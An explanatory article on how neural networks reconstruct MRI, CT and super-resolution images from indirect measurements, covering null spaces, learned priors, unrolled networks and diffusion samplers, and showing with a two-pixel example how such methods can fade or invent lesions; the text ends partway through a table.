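# Learned image reconstruction: how it works, where its errors hide and how to assure it

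## How an image is computed from indirect measurements

Image reconstruction means computing an image from indirect measurements. A camera lens projects an image directly onto the sensor, but an MRI scanner records radio signals from the body, and a CT scanner records how much of an X-ray beam passes through it. In both cases, a computer has to work out the anatomy from the measurements. A similar calculation turns a coarse satellite image into a sharper one. Neural networks now do much of this work, but the gap they fill between measurements and image existed before them and can be seen in a single equation.

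### The forward model

y = Ax + e

Here x is the object, written as a list of pixel values. A is a known rule, usually a matrix, that turns any such list into the readings a noiseless instrument would give. The noise is e, and y is the list of readings the instrument actually produced. Engineers call this the forward model because it runs from the object to the data. Anyone who knows the physics of the scanner can compute Ax for any x. Recovering x from y is the inverse problem, which is harder. *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Ongie, Jalal et al., 2020) gives A for a range of imaging tasks. Together, MRI, CT and super-resolution show the main ways an instrument can fall short.

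In MRI, a receiver coil close to the patient samples spatial frequencies. Each sample gives the strength of one ripple pattern in the image, and the grid of samples is called k-space. The centre of the grid holds the coarse ripples, which carry broad shading, and the outer parts hold the fine ripples, which carry edges and texture. If the grid is full, an inverse Fourier transform in effect adds the ripples back together and recovers the image, apart from noise.

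Filling the grid takes time, and an MRI examination can easily run past 30 minutes (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018, *fastMRI*). Scanners therefore skip lines of k-space. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the data in a full scan to the data collected. The fastMRI dataset, a public collection of raw scans from Facebook AI Research and New York University, uses factors of four and eight in its test problems. Its sampling patterns always include a central block of lines, 8% of the total at fourfold acceleration and 4% at eightfold, and spread the other sampled lines over the rest of the grid.

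Modern scanners partly compensate for the missing measurements by using several receiver coils at once, a technique called parallel imaging. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, so each supplies a slightly different set of equations about the same image. With n coils, the scan could in theory run n times faster, but in practice noise increases as fewer lines are measured. In 2018, Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical speedup at two to three times. Scanning much faster than that requires assumptions about the image.

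In CT, the reason to accept noisier or fewer measurements is to reduce the patient's radiation dose. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and A (the discrete Radon transform) adds up the attenuation along each ray. Radiographers usually lower the dose by turning down the tube current, which makes every reading noisier. A more radical approach is to take only every second or every fourth projection, without making each one noisier. Willemink and Noël (2018), in *The evolution of image reconstruction for CT*, call this sparse-sampling CT, which at the time required X-ray tubes that were not yet available. In the equation, a lower tube current makes e larger, while sparse sampling removes rows from A.

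In super-resolution, the instrument is too coarse. Each pixel of a satellite camera, for example, covers a patch of ground and averages everything in it. Here A blurs the fine image and then keeps only some of its points, and the task is to recover the fine image.

### What the measurements leave open

An inverse problem is ill-posed when, without further information, its solution is "highly unstable, highly undetermined, or both" (*Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems*, 2018).

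An underdetermined problem has too few measurements for the number of pixels, so some changes to the image leave the noise-free measurements unchanged. The set of all such changes is the null space of A. For an accelerated MRI scan with a single, evenly sensitive coil, the null space contains every pattern made up only of the ripples that the scanner skipped. Adding any such pattern to the image, at any strength, would not change those measurements, so infinitely many images fit the same scan.

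A two-pixel example shows the difficulty. Suppose a sensor records only the average of two pixels, so that A = (½, ½), and it reads 5 with negligible noise. The images (5,5), (2,8) and (8,2) all fit this reading. The difference between (2,8) and (5,5) is (−3,3), which averages to zero, as does every other multiple of (−1,1). These multiples form the sensor's null space.

One way to check a reconstruction is to run it through the forward model and compare the predicted measurements with the actual ones. The difference is called the residual. If it is no larger than noise can explain, the reconstruction is data-consistent. All three images in the two-pixel example have a residual of exactly zero, so no data-consistency check can tell them apart, however strict it is.

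Knowledge of which objects exist can separate images that give the same reading. Suppose that in some population, 95% of the objects that give a reading of 5 are flat, (5,5), and the other 5% have a lesion, (2,8). No object in this population looks like (8,2), so that image is ruled out even though it also fits the reading. The feasible set, meaning all realistic images that fit the measurement within the noise, then contains only the flat image and the lesion image. For a real scan, the feasible set is far too large to list. A prior is whatever a method assumes or has learned about what images usually look like, and the 95-to-5 split is a complete prior for this tiny problem. It makes the flat image the better bet for a reading of 5, but it can't establish which of the two objects is in the scanner.

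Instability, the other half of the definition, appears when we add a second sensor that weights the first pixel by 0.50 and the second by 0.51. Two readings are now enough, in principle, to determine the two pixels. But the flat object gives 5.05 on the new sensor and the lesion gives 5.08, so an error of 0.03 in that reading is enough to confuse one with the other. Real scanners take many nearly identical measurements like these. Comparing the number of measurements with the number of pixels therefore understates how much a method has to assume.

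### Filtered back-projection

Any method for an ill-posed problem must select one image among those that differ only in the null space, and must keep small errors in the data from becoming large errors in the image. *Big in Japan* (2018) sets out both requirements for networks and older methods. Methods differ in how explicitly they meet these requirements.

CT started with an iterative method, the algebraic reconstruction technique, which Gordon and colleagues presented in December 1970. Computers were then too slow for it, so filtered back-projection, a much simpler calculation, replaced it and remained the standard for decades (Willemink and Noël). The first commercial iterative method for CT arrived only in 2009.

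Filtered back-projection takes each projection and smears it back across the image along the rays that produced it. Dense material shows up where many smears overlap. Smearing alone gives a blurred picture, so a filter first strengthens the fine detail in each projection. The method is fast and, with plenty of clean projections, accurate. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists the method's assumptions: accurate measurements, enough angles, and little noise or scatter. The method gives a reading based on a few photons the same weight as one based on many, and the filter strengthens noise along with detail.

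It also contains an implicit prior. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) point out in *Robust Uncertainty Principles* that such algorithms in effect set every unobserved frequency to zero. This is a choice from the null space, and a poor one for most bodies. In their test, they sampled an image along 22 radial lines in the frequency plane, with 512 samples per line, and setting the remaining frequencies to zero produced severe artefacts throughout the image.

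### Penalties and sparsity

The alternative is to state the prior openly and let the computer search for the image that best balances it against the data. The reconstruction is then the x that minimises

||Ax − y||² + λR(x)

The first term is the squared size of the residual. R(x) is a penalty, also called a regulariser, which is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. If the noise is Gaussian and R is, up to scale, the negative logarithm of the prior probability of x, the minimiser is the most probable image given the measurements.

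Willemink and Noël describe how fully iterative CT products compute an image. The program makes a first image, projects it forward to get artificial raw data, compares these with the measured raw data, corrects the image and removes some noise with the penalty. It then repeats the process from the forward projection until the difference stops shrinking. In the studies they review, iterative methods cut the dose by 23 to 76% without a loss of image quality, though the lower dose sometimes made low-contrast lesions harder to see.

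A popular penalty is total variation, which adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 has a total variation of 6, all from the one jump. Noise that changes the row to 2, 3, 2, 8, 7, 8 raises the total to 10. Penalising total variation therefore removes the noise but keeps the edge, which plain smoothing would blur.

The same arithmetic shows that the penalty also erases small, faint features. In the simplest case, A just copies the image, here a row of pixels with a bright spot that is w pixels wide and brighter than a long flat background by h. If the reconstruction gives the spot a lower height k, the penalty contributes 2λk and the data term contributes w(h − k)², and their sum is smallest at k = h − λ/w. So every spot loses λ/w of its contrast, and a spot that starts out fainter than λ/w vanishes. Zbontar and colleagues,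 who used total variation as their classical baseline, also note that it tends to remove detail.

They also show how much the error depends on λ. For single-coil knee scans without fat suppression, they compared each result with a reference image made from the complete data. At fourfold acceleration, the squared error, as a fraction of the reference image's squared size, fell from 0.0355 at λ = 0.0001 to 0.0287 at λ = 0.01, then rose to 0.0522 at λ = 1. At eightfold acceleration, with half as much data, the best setting was λ = 0.1, which gives the prior more weight, and the error was still higher, at 0.0537.

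Total variation became famous through compressed sensing, a theory of when an image can be recovered from fewer measurements than are normally needed. The theory relies on sparsity, which means that most of the numbers describing the image are zero, or become zero after a suitable transformation. Candes and colleagues took the data from their 22 radial lines, looked for the image with the smallest total variation that matched every sample, and recovered the original exactly. They explained this with a theorem about signals of length N for which m frequencies chosen at random are known. If the number of nonzero values is below a constant times m/log N, minimising the sum of absolute values recovers the signal exactly, with high probability. In their numerical trials, the recovery rate was above 90% as long as the number of nonzero values was at most an eighth of the number of samples.

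This is a strong result, but the test image was a drawing made of uniform patches, which is what total variation assumes. Anatomy is only roughly sparse and real data are noisy, so images of patients can at best be close approximations.

The theorem also relies on random sampling to make bad sets of frequencies unlikely. Candes and colleagues give a counterexample in which a signal of 256 points has a spike at every sixteenth point. Its Fourier transform is nonzero at only 16 evenly spaced frequencies. An instrument that measures only the other 240 frequencies, 94% of the total, records nothing but zeros because the entire signal lies in its null space, and the reconstruction is blank.

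In MRI this is one reason to skip lines irregularly. Evenly spaced gaps produce clear, overlapping ghost copies of the image, whereas irregular gaps spread the same error out into something closer to noise, as *Ultrafast MRI and diffusion-weighted imaging* explains. A sparsity penalty can then remove most of it. The fastMRI team sampled lines at random for knees but used even spacing for brains, because even spacing is easier to implement on existing machines.

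### What the errors of these methods look like

Each of these methods produces its own kind of error. Filtered back-projection spreads a wrong reading back along the line it came from, so the error appears as a streak. *Learned Shrinkage Approach for Low-Dose Reconstruction in Computed Tomography* notes that streaks typically radiate from bone or metal implants. Iterative CT methods tend to oversmooth. *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction* describes blurred edges and a "plastic-like look". Total variation, when weighted too heavily, turns gentle shading into flat patches with steps between them, because the penalty is lowest for flat patches.

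A trained reader tends to recognise such marks because they follow the geometry of the scanner or the form of the penalty rather than the anatomy. A streak, for example, runs straight through liver, spine and air. The marks also recur from one patient to the next, so a radiologist who has seen a few hundred scans from a machine has had a chance to learn them.

The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming. Sartoretti, Reischauer and colleagues (2018), in *Common artefacts encountered on images acquired with combined compressed sensing and SENSE*, reviewed four months of routine scans at a Swiss hospital that had adopted a commercial form of compressed sensing. They found three kinds of artefact, which they named for their appearance as wax layer, linear streaks and starry sky (a grainy speckle). Of 739 brain scans of one common type (3D FLAIR), 73% had none of these, and 15% had the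 starry sky. The radiologists judged the wax layer and the starry sky only slightly disturbing and the streaks even less so. They saw no effect on their reading of the images, but nobody tested that impression against confirmed diagnoses. Sartoretti and colleagues also warn that compressed-sensing artefacts are "often not easily recognisable", so radiologists have to learn to recognise those of each new technique.

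Readers also recognize features that the reconstruction has added much more easily than they notice ones it has removed. If the penalty flattens a faint lesion, nothing in the image shows where it was. At most, a reader can infer from the image's general smoothness that faint lesions may be missing.

### Priors that come from example images

All the penalties above are short, hand-designed formulas. Total variation encodes an assumption about neighbouring pixels and contains no information about knees or brains. It can sharpen an edge that the data support, but it cannot produce a plausible meniscus where the data contain no evidence of one.

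Deep learning changes where the prior comes from. As *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) describes, the designer of a sparse regularisation method explicitly chooses the set of images it is built for, whereas a deep learning method has only training images and their measurements, sampled from a set that nobody chose. Networks trained to turn measurements into images can learn how thick cartilage usually is, where vessels usually branch and what texture bone usually has, and they can use all of this to fill the null space.

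A learned prior is far richer than any formula, which is why learned reconstructions can look so much better at high acceleration. It also changes what mistakes look like. Gottschling and colleagues show a network reconstruction with a false feature that "cannot easily be dismissed as unphysical". In a training set drawn from the two-pixel population, every hundred objects with a reading of 5 would include ninety-five flat ones and five with a lesion, and the reading could not distinguish them.

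## Networks trained to turn measurements into images

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs thousands of examples through the formula and, after each small batch, changes the parameters slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. In image reconstruction, the right answer is usually an image from a full scan.

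Engineers must still decide how the measurements enter the formula. A U-Net starts from a rough image made from the measurements and doesn't use them again, while an unrolled network uses them at every stage.

### Cleaning a rough first image

In the U-Net approach, an older method that accounts for the physics of the scan turns the measurements into a rough image, and the network then cleans it up. In MRI, the computer writes zeros into the k-space positions that the scanner skipped and applies the inverse Fourier transform. This zero-filled image has roughly the right shading, but the missing lines cause ghosts and blur throughout it. In CT, the rough image can come from filtered back-projection of a low-dose scan.

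*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) counts the U-Net among the most prevalent models in research on accelerated MRI. The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, slides small filters across the image. A three-by-three filter, for example, multiplies each of the nine pixels it covers by a learned weight and adds up the products. One filter might respond to vertical edges and another to a particular kind of stripe, and each produces its own map of the image. The encoder then halves the resolution of the maps, filters them again, and repeats this several times. In a typical version, four halvings shrink a 320 × 320 image to maps of 20 × 20, so a three-by-three patch of a map spans about 48 × 48 pixels of the original.

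The network needs this reach because the ripples lost with a missing k-space line run across the whole image. Bright fat on one side of a knee can therefore leave a ghost on the other, and a few neighbouring pixels rarely contain enough information to separate the ghost from tissue.

The coarse maps no longer show exactly where an edge lies. The second half of the network, the decoder, doubles their resolution step by step until they are back at full size. At each size, a skip connection supplies a copy of the encoder's maps from before the shrinking, which still hold the precise edges. A final filter merges everything into one image. (The descent and climb give the network its U-shaped diagram and its name.)

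After a U-Net receives the rough image, no step compares its output with the measurements y, so it can return an image that contradicts the scan. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) raise the related objection that it is unclear which inverse problem a network solves when it maps measurements directly to images.

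They describe a compromise called MoDL, which keeps the penalised search from the previous section and uses the network only inside the penalty:

R(x) = ||x − F(x)||²

Here F is a trained denoising network. The penalty is small when F leaves the image almost unchanged, so the search favours images that fit the data and contain little that F would remove as noise.

### Returning to the measurements at every stage

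The iterative methods in the previous section repeat a cycle of comparing, correcting and denoising until the image stops changing. An unrolled network fixes the number of cycles in advance and learns the denoising part from examples. Each cycle includes a step towards the measurements:

x ← x − ηAᵀ(Ax − y)

Ax − y is the residual of the current image, and Aᵀ, the transpose of A, maps it back to the pixels. For a single-coil MRI scan, Aᵀ places the residual at the sampled positions of k-space, puts zeros everywhere else and transforms the result into an image. The step size η sets how much of this image to subtract.

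In the two-pixel example, suppose the current image is (4,8). Its average is 6, but the sensor measured 5, so the residual is 1. Aᵀ turns this into (½,½), and with η = 2 the step subtracts (1,1) and gives (3,7). The average is now correct. The difference between the pixels is still 4, and further steps of this kind would not change it, because Aᵀ always changes both pixels equally. The null-space part of the final image therefore comes entirely from the starting image and the learned corrections.

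Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*, built an early network of this kind. Three years later, Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, published the version that researchers now commonly use as a benchmark. It carries out the cycle in k-space:

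k ← k − ηM(k − k̃) + G(k)

Here k is the current estimate of the full grid for every coil, and k̃ holds the measurements. M is a mask that sets the positions the scanner skipped to zero, so the middle term pulls only the sampled positions towards their measured values. G is the learned correction. It transforms k into coil images, merges them into one image, runs that image through a U-Net, and converts the result back to k-space for each coil. The computer calculates both changes from the same k and adds them to k. It performs this update 12 times, using a U-Net with its own parameters each time. It then applies a last inverse Fourier transform and merges the coil images to produce the final image. Training adjusts all 12 U-Nets together to bring that image closer to the reference image.

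In MRI, A itself is partly unknown because it depends on how sensitive each coil is to each point of the body, which changes with the patient and the coil position. Hammernik and colleagues estimated these sensitivities from the centre of k-space with a classical method, which works poorly when the scan has few central lines. Sriram and colleagues instead added a small network to estimate them, with about half a million of the model's 30 million parameters.

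They also tested which changes mattered, using knee scans at eightfold acceleration with evenly spaced lines. They scored the images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The 2017 design scored 0.782. Replacing its small correction networks with U-Nets, which gave it a much larger learned prior, raised the score to 0.889. Working in k-space and learning the coil sensitivities added only another 0.004.

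On brain scans at eightfold acceleration, the full network had a normalised squared error of 0.008, compared with 0.023 for a plain U-Net. This suggests that returning to the measurements helps, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

An unrolled network doesn't guarantee data consistency. G changes the values at the sampled positions as well as the skipped ones, and no step after the twelfth update moves them back toward the measurements. Some designs finish by overwriting the sampled positions with the measured values. With a single coil, this brings the residual to zero but leaves the skipped lines as the network filled them in.

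### Training with and without full scans

Supervised training starts from complete scans. *MosaicMRI* (Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example, using raw scans of joints, spines and other parts of the skeleton from 854 patients. For each slice, a computer makes a reference image from the full k-space data. It then simulates a faster scan by deleting lines at random outside the central block, as in the fastMRI knee tests. The network reconstructs an image from the remaining data, and a loss function expresses the difference between this image and the reference as a single number. The computer works out how a small change in each parameter would affect that number, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Sriram and colleagues went through their training scans 50 times in this way.

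The simulation is convenient because one full scan can supply many training examples with different lines missing. But it makes the task a little easier than reconstructing a real fast scan. A slow scan with lines deleted still has the motion and timing of a slow scan, whereas a real fast scan may use different settings and image the patient at a different moment. The reference image also contains noise, so a network can score slightly worse for producing a more accurate image.

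Sometimes no full scan exists. A heart keeps beating, and a contrast agent passes through a tumour only once. Self-supervised training gets around this by splitting the lines that the scanner did measure into two groups, y₁ and y₂. The network f reconstructs an image from y₁ alone. The forward model for the second group, A₂, predicts the held-out lines from that image, and training minimises the error of the prediction:

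||A₂f(y₁) − y₂||²

The random split changes each time, so any line might be held out and the network must learn to fill in every line well. After training, the network receives all the measured lines. Noise in y₂ raises the loss but does not change which prediction is best, provided the noise averages zero and is independent of y₁.

With this method, a network can only learn what some scan in the training set has measured. If every scan skips the same lines, no held-out data test the network's output for those lines. In the two-pixel example, a sensor that records only averages could never reveal that 5% of the objects have a lesion. If some of the training objects also had a reading of the first pixel, a network could learn to predict that reading from the average.

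### What squared error does to a rare lesion

The prediction it would learn is 4.85, and a short calculation shows why. Take the hundred training objects that give a reading of 5, of which 95 are flat, (5,5), and five have a lesion, (2,8). The network receives the same input for all of them, so it has to return the same image for all of them. If it gives the first pixel the value a, its average squared error on that pixel is

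0.95(a − 5)² + 0.05(a − 2)²

This is smallest at a = 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = 4.85. The same calculation gives 5.15 for the second pixel, so the trained network returns (4.85, 5.15).

If a network is trained on squared error, its output will approach the posterior mean, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough examples. The posterior is the probability of each possible image, given the measurements and the prior, and its mean is the average of those images weighted by their probabilities.

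The network does well by the standard set for it. Its squared error, summed over both pixels, averages 0.855, compared with 0.900 for always returning the flat image and 17.1 for always returning the lesion image. But in a patient with the lesion the two pixels differ by 6, and in the reconstruction they differ by only 0.3. The lesion keeps 5% of its contrast, which is exactly its posterior probability, and noise in a real image would easily hide it. The reconstructions of the 95 healthy objects show the same faint trace of a lesion, although none of those objects has one.

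The reconstruction still averages exactly 5, so its residual is zero. With more pixels, the network does the same averaging over every detail that the measurements do not determine, and the result tends to look smooth.

Adding more lesions to the training set does not solve the problem. With 50 flat objects and 50 lesions, the network would return (3.5, 6.5), which shows a half-strength lesion in every healthy patient. Better measurements help because they move the probability of the lesion towards 0 or 1.

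The result depends on the loss. Training on absolute error leads to the median of each pixel instead of the mean. Here that is (5,5), and the lesion disappears completely. Sriram and colleagues trained their network to maximise SSIM. For the two pixels, maximising SSIM with its usual constants also gives an almost perfectly flat image, because any visible difference between them lowers the total score on the 95 flat objects by more than it raises it on the other five.

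Engineers can also reward realism, for example by training a second network to tell reconstructions from real images and penalising the first whenever the second succeeds. No object in the population looks like (4.85, 5.15), so this loss pushes the network towards either the flat image or the lesion. The output becomes sharper, but when it is wrong, it shows a full-strength lesion that isn't there or leaves out a real one entirely.

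A test by Arguello and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared an end-to-end variational network with an image-to-image model that produces very realistic pictures but was trained without a data-consistency term. They measured accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means roughly half the squared error. At fourfold acceleration, the variational network reached 41.6 dB and the image-to-image model about 33 dB, close to the 32.3 dB of a classical method. The researchers suspect that the image-to-image model hallucinated content that did not fit the measurements.

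### Larger networks and broader training data

Recent work has mostly kept the unrolled design and made the learned part bigger. *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* (2026) still credits unrolled networks with state-of-the-art results. Much of the testing uses heart scans because the CMRxRecon competition series supplies the data. The 2025 edition included 600 subjects, scanners from four manufacturers and training data at accelerations of 8, 16 and 24, according to *CRUNet-MR-Univ* (2026).

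*SDUM* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrolled network with 18 stages and 759 million parameters, about 25 times as many as the end-to-end variational network. It corrects images with transformers instead of U-Nets. Transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly. The network also receives a code for the sampling pattern and acceleration factor, so it can handle many kinds of scan.

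The same trained model came first in all four parts of the 2025 comparison. It beat the runner-up by 0.26 dB (about 6% less squared error) on scans from hospitals absent from its training data, and by 1.04 dB (about 21% less) on scans of children, which were also absent.

In the same paper, PSNR rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters as the network grew from one stage to 18, so each doubling of the parameters added roughly the same amount. Widening a single stage helped less. Training on all the data instead of 40% of it added 0.46 dB. Halving the resolution more times inside each stage made the results worse, because it tended to oversmooth fine structures and weaken the contrast of small lesions.

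A second cardiac model, CardioMM, also takes a written description of the scan as input. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments*, gathered raw data from 13 centres and 1,504 people and trained the model on part of it. A text encoder converts details such as the body region, scanner settings and sampling pattern into numbers that guide the image corrections. At accelerations of 8 to 24, the model averaged 37.94 dB on centres represented in its training data, compared with 37.26 dB for the same design without the text. At a European centre absent from the training data, it reached 32.28 dB, 0.57 dB better than the strongest competitor.

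CardioMM's evaluation covers not only pixel scores but also ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. At eightfold acceleration, the average difference between the values from the reconstruction and the full scan was only 0.58 percentage points, but for about 95% of patients the difference fell anywhere between −6.5 and +7.6 points. An error at either end of that range could matter for a patient near a treatment threshold.

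*Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025), which summarizes the previous year's competition, identifies two ways to make a model work across many kinds of scan: learned prompts that adapt the network to the scan, and stronger data consistency. The two cardiac models use versions of both.

Combining body parts is a separate question from combining cardiac protocols. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, found that networks trained on a mixture of scanners and anatomies did at least as well as networks trained on one. Arguello and colleagues extended the test to ten regions of the skeleton, and their results at eightfold acceleration depend heavily on the type of network:

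| Network, tested on knees | Trained on knees only | Trained on all regions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 34.01 dB | 37.47 dB |
| End-to-end variational network | 37.95 dB | 38.09 dB |

The transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images, so it probably gains more from extra examples of any kind. The variational network had little left to gain, and on one common type of shoulder scan it did no better with all 61,903 training slices than with the 8,534 that showed shoulders. The whole main dataset comes from one scanner model at one site, so these gains are weak evidence about other manufacturers' scanners.

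Some groups use foundation models, large networks that others have already trained on huge general collections of data, often ordinary photographs. *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* reports that such models, with their parameters frozen, can compete with specialised networks in some settings and occasionally beat them. *On the Utility of Foundation Models for Fast MRI* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to steer reconstructions towards the general appearance of good scans. *OmniMRI* (2025) comes closest to a single general-purpose model, reconstructing images of the brain, breast, prostate and knee in response to a written instruction.

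It is still uncertain how much the general training contributes. *Beyond Training from Scratch* (2026) points out that earlier studies placed foundation models inside larger reconstruction systems, which makes it hard to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the rest of the system. For now, the measured evidence is stronger for unrolled networks trained on varied MRI data.

### Built into the scanner or added afterwards

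The products used in hospitals are more conservative than these research models. They typically make scans two to four times faster, and most let the scanner collect a noisier or coarser image in less time, then restore its quality. Most of these algorithms are built on the U-Net. Manufacturers disclose little else about how their products work because they compete with one another. A hospital usually can't find out which loss function a network was trained with or which patients its training images came from, although the two-pixel example shows how much both affect the network's output.

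Some tools work on k-space and come as part of the scanner manufacturer's software. They use the full complex signal, both its strength (magnitude) and its timing (phase), and can compare a reconstruction with the measurements. They often run only on newer machines, which is a drawback for hospitals. The radiologist generally has no access to the network's input data, and it may not be obvious that a network has processed the image.

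Other tools work in image space. They take the finished image from any manufacturer's scanner and return a cleaner or sharper one, which makes them a cheap upgrade for old machines. The finished image usually lacks the phase and the separate coil signals, so the tool cannot run a proper data-consistency check against the original measurements. But the original image is still available, and a radiologist who doubts a detail can compare the two. In the two-pixel example, the radiologist would see the original reading of 5 next to the network's (4.85, 5.15).

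Too few studies directly compare image-space and k-space tools to show which gives more accurate images. In a retrospective study of 7,346 examinations on ten clinical scanners, the image-space tool cut scan time by up to 53% and the time patients spent in the room by up to 41%. The k-space tool cut scan time by up to 27% and did not substantially change room time. The study included only one product of each kind, so the differences may reflect how the hospital set them up as much as where in the reconstruction the network operates.

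Some manufacturers let the hospital choose how strongly the network removes noise, and the best setting can vary with the body region and the type of scan. Both kinds of tool replace the slower scan, so staff have to choose the setting without the most useful comparison, a full scan of the same patient. Even a radiologist who can see the network's input has no such scan to check the result against.

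## Generative models that supply the missing detail

Most of the networks in the previous section learn to invert a particular kind of measurement, so engineers may have to retrain them when the sampling pattern or noise level changes. A network can instead learn from images alone. Engineers then use the forward model A only when they reconstruct an image, so the same network can act as the prior for any instrument whose A they know.

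### A denoiser in place of the penalty

Algorithms for the penalised search described earlier often alternate between two steps. One improves the fit to the data. The other takes the current image z and lowers the penalty R without moving far from z, by finding the x that minimises

½||x − z||² + τR(x)

This step is the same penalised search for the case where A copies the image unchanged, so it removes noise from z. Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg (2013), in *Plug-and-Play priors for model based reconstruction*, therefore replaced it with a ready-made denoiser and no longer had to write down R.

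Kamilov, Bouman and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Methods for Integrating Physical and Learned Models in Computational Imaging*, review the methods that grew out of this idea. One of the simplest repeats two lines:

z ← x − γAᵀ(Ax − y)

x ← D(z)

The first line is the same step that an unrolled network takes to bring the image closer to the measurements. D is the denoiser, usually a network that has learned to remove artificial noise from clean pictures. D does not depend on the scanner. Kamilov and colleagues used one denoiser for both twofold and fourfold super-resolution and changed only A. In an MRI example, they used a variant of the method to adapt a network trained for four-minute scans to two-minute scans with half as many lines.

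However, the method generally no longer minimises an objective, because most denoising networks don't correspond to any penalty R. This also means that nobody can write down the prior they impose. If the iteration converges, it stops where the denoiser removes exactly what the data step adds. Engineers can guarantee convergence by limiting how strongly the denoiser reacts to small changes in its input and placing some conditions on the data step.

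The method's final image can depend on its starting image. Consider the two-pixel population in which every object gives a reading of 5, with an ideal denoiser for noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the method starts from the flat image (5,5), it stays there. If it starts from the lesion (2,8), the denoiser returns about (2.007, 7.993), the data step changes nothing because the average is still 5, and the method stays near the lesion. In both cases the user gets one image, with no indication that the other was 19 times more or less likely.

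### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is a denoiser for every level of noise, from a faint grain to noise that drowns the picture completely. In training, a computer takes a clean image x₀, picks a noise level σ and adds random noise z:

xₜ = x₀ + σz

The network receives xₜ and σ and learns to predict x₀ with the smallest squared error. As with any network trained this way, the ideal output is a posterior mean, here the mean of the clean images that could lie behind xₜ. Call it x̂₀. It also gives the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest:

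s(xₜ) = (x̂₀ − xₜ)/σ²

Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, explain why noise is added. Real images fill only a very small part of the space of possible pixel values, so a network has no examples from which to learn the score elsewhere. Adding noise spreads the examples across the whole space.

To make a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in many small steps. If a step reduces the noise variance by δ, the update is

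x ← x + δs(x) + √δ z

with fresh random noise z each time. With an exact score and small enough steps, the finished images appear as often as they do in the training population. For the two-pixel population, x̂₀ begins at (4.85, 5.15), the same average that the squared-error network returned. As the noise falls, it moves to (5,5) in 95% of runs and to (2,8) in the other 5%.

### Adding a pull towards the measurements

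So far the model produces random images of the right kind, unrelated to any patient. Bayes' rule supplies the connection to a scan. The score of the posterior is the sum of two directions:

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The first is the learned score, and the second is a pull towards images that would have produced the measurements. For a clean image, this pull is easy to calculate as the residual mapped back to the pixels and divided by the variance of the measurement noise. But xₜ is noisy, so calculating the exact pull means averaging p(y | x₀) over every clean image that could have produced xₜ, which is infeasible for real images.

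Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, get around this by testing only one image, the denoised estimate x̂₀. Their method, usually shortened to DPS, makes this update:

xₜ₋₁ = x′ₜ₋₁ − ζ∇||y − A(x̂₀(xₜ))||²

Here x′ₜ₋₁ is the result of the ordinary reverse step, ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ, and ζ sets the strength of the pull. The second term uses p(y | x̂₀) as an approximation of p(y | xₜ). *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) lists another approximation, which is that the score used in x′ₜ₋₁ and x̂₀ comes from a trained network rather than being the true score.

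*Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) reports that the DPS approximation may become inaccurate at the noisiest steps. Suppose instead that half the objects are dark, (2,2), and half are bright, (8,8), and the sensor reads 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1. Near the start, xₜ does not indicate which object is present, so x̂₀ is (5,5), which matches neither. The DPS gradient towards the bright object is then nine times the correct one. Once xₜ favours the bright object with 90% probability, the gradient is still about three times too large. Because this factor keeps changing, no single value of ζ corrects it. The excess pushes towards the right object in this case, but in general the finished images no longer follow the posterior.

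Daras and colleagues describe a family of samplers that come closer to the true posterior by running random chains or by tracking many candidate images together. *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (2025) uses such an ensemble of candidates to avoid the DPS approximation. For linear forward models, *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) treats each independent pattern in the image separately. The sampler relies on the measurements of a pattern when they are well above the noise, and mainly on the learned prior otherwise. Patterns in the null space do not affect the measurements, so the prior alone determines them. The paper includes a proof that the sampler's draws are consistent with the posterior.

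All these methods keep the flexibility of plug-and-play. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies DPS to electrical impedance tomography, which maps conductivity inside an object from electrical measurements at its surface.

### One draw shown as the answer

Even if the engineering problems were solved and a sampler drew from the exact posterior, it would return the lesion in 5% of its images in the two-pixel example. Whether an image shows the lesion would not depend on whether the patient has one, because the sampler receives the same reading of 5 for every patient.

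Among 1,000 patients with this reading, 50 have the lesion. If the sampler draws one image for each patient, the average outcome is:

| | Image shows the lesion | Image is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 patients with the lesion | 2.5 | 47.5 |
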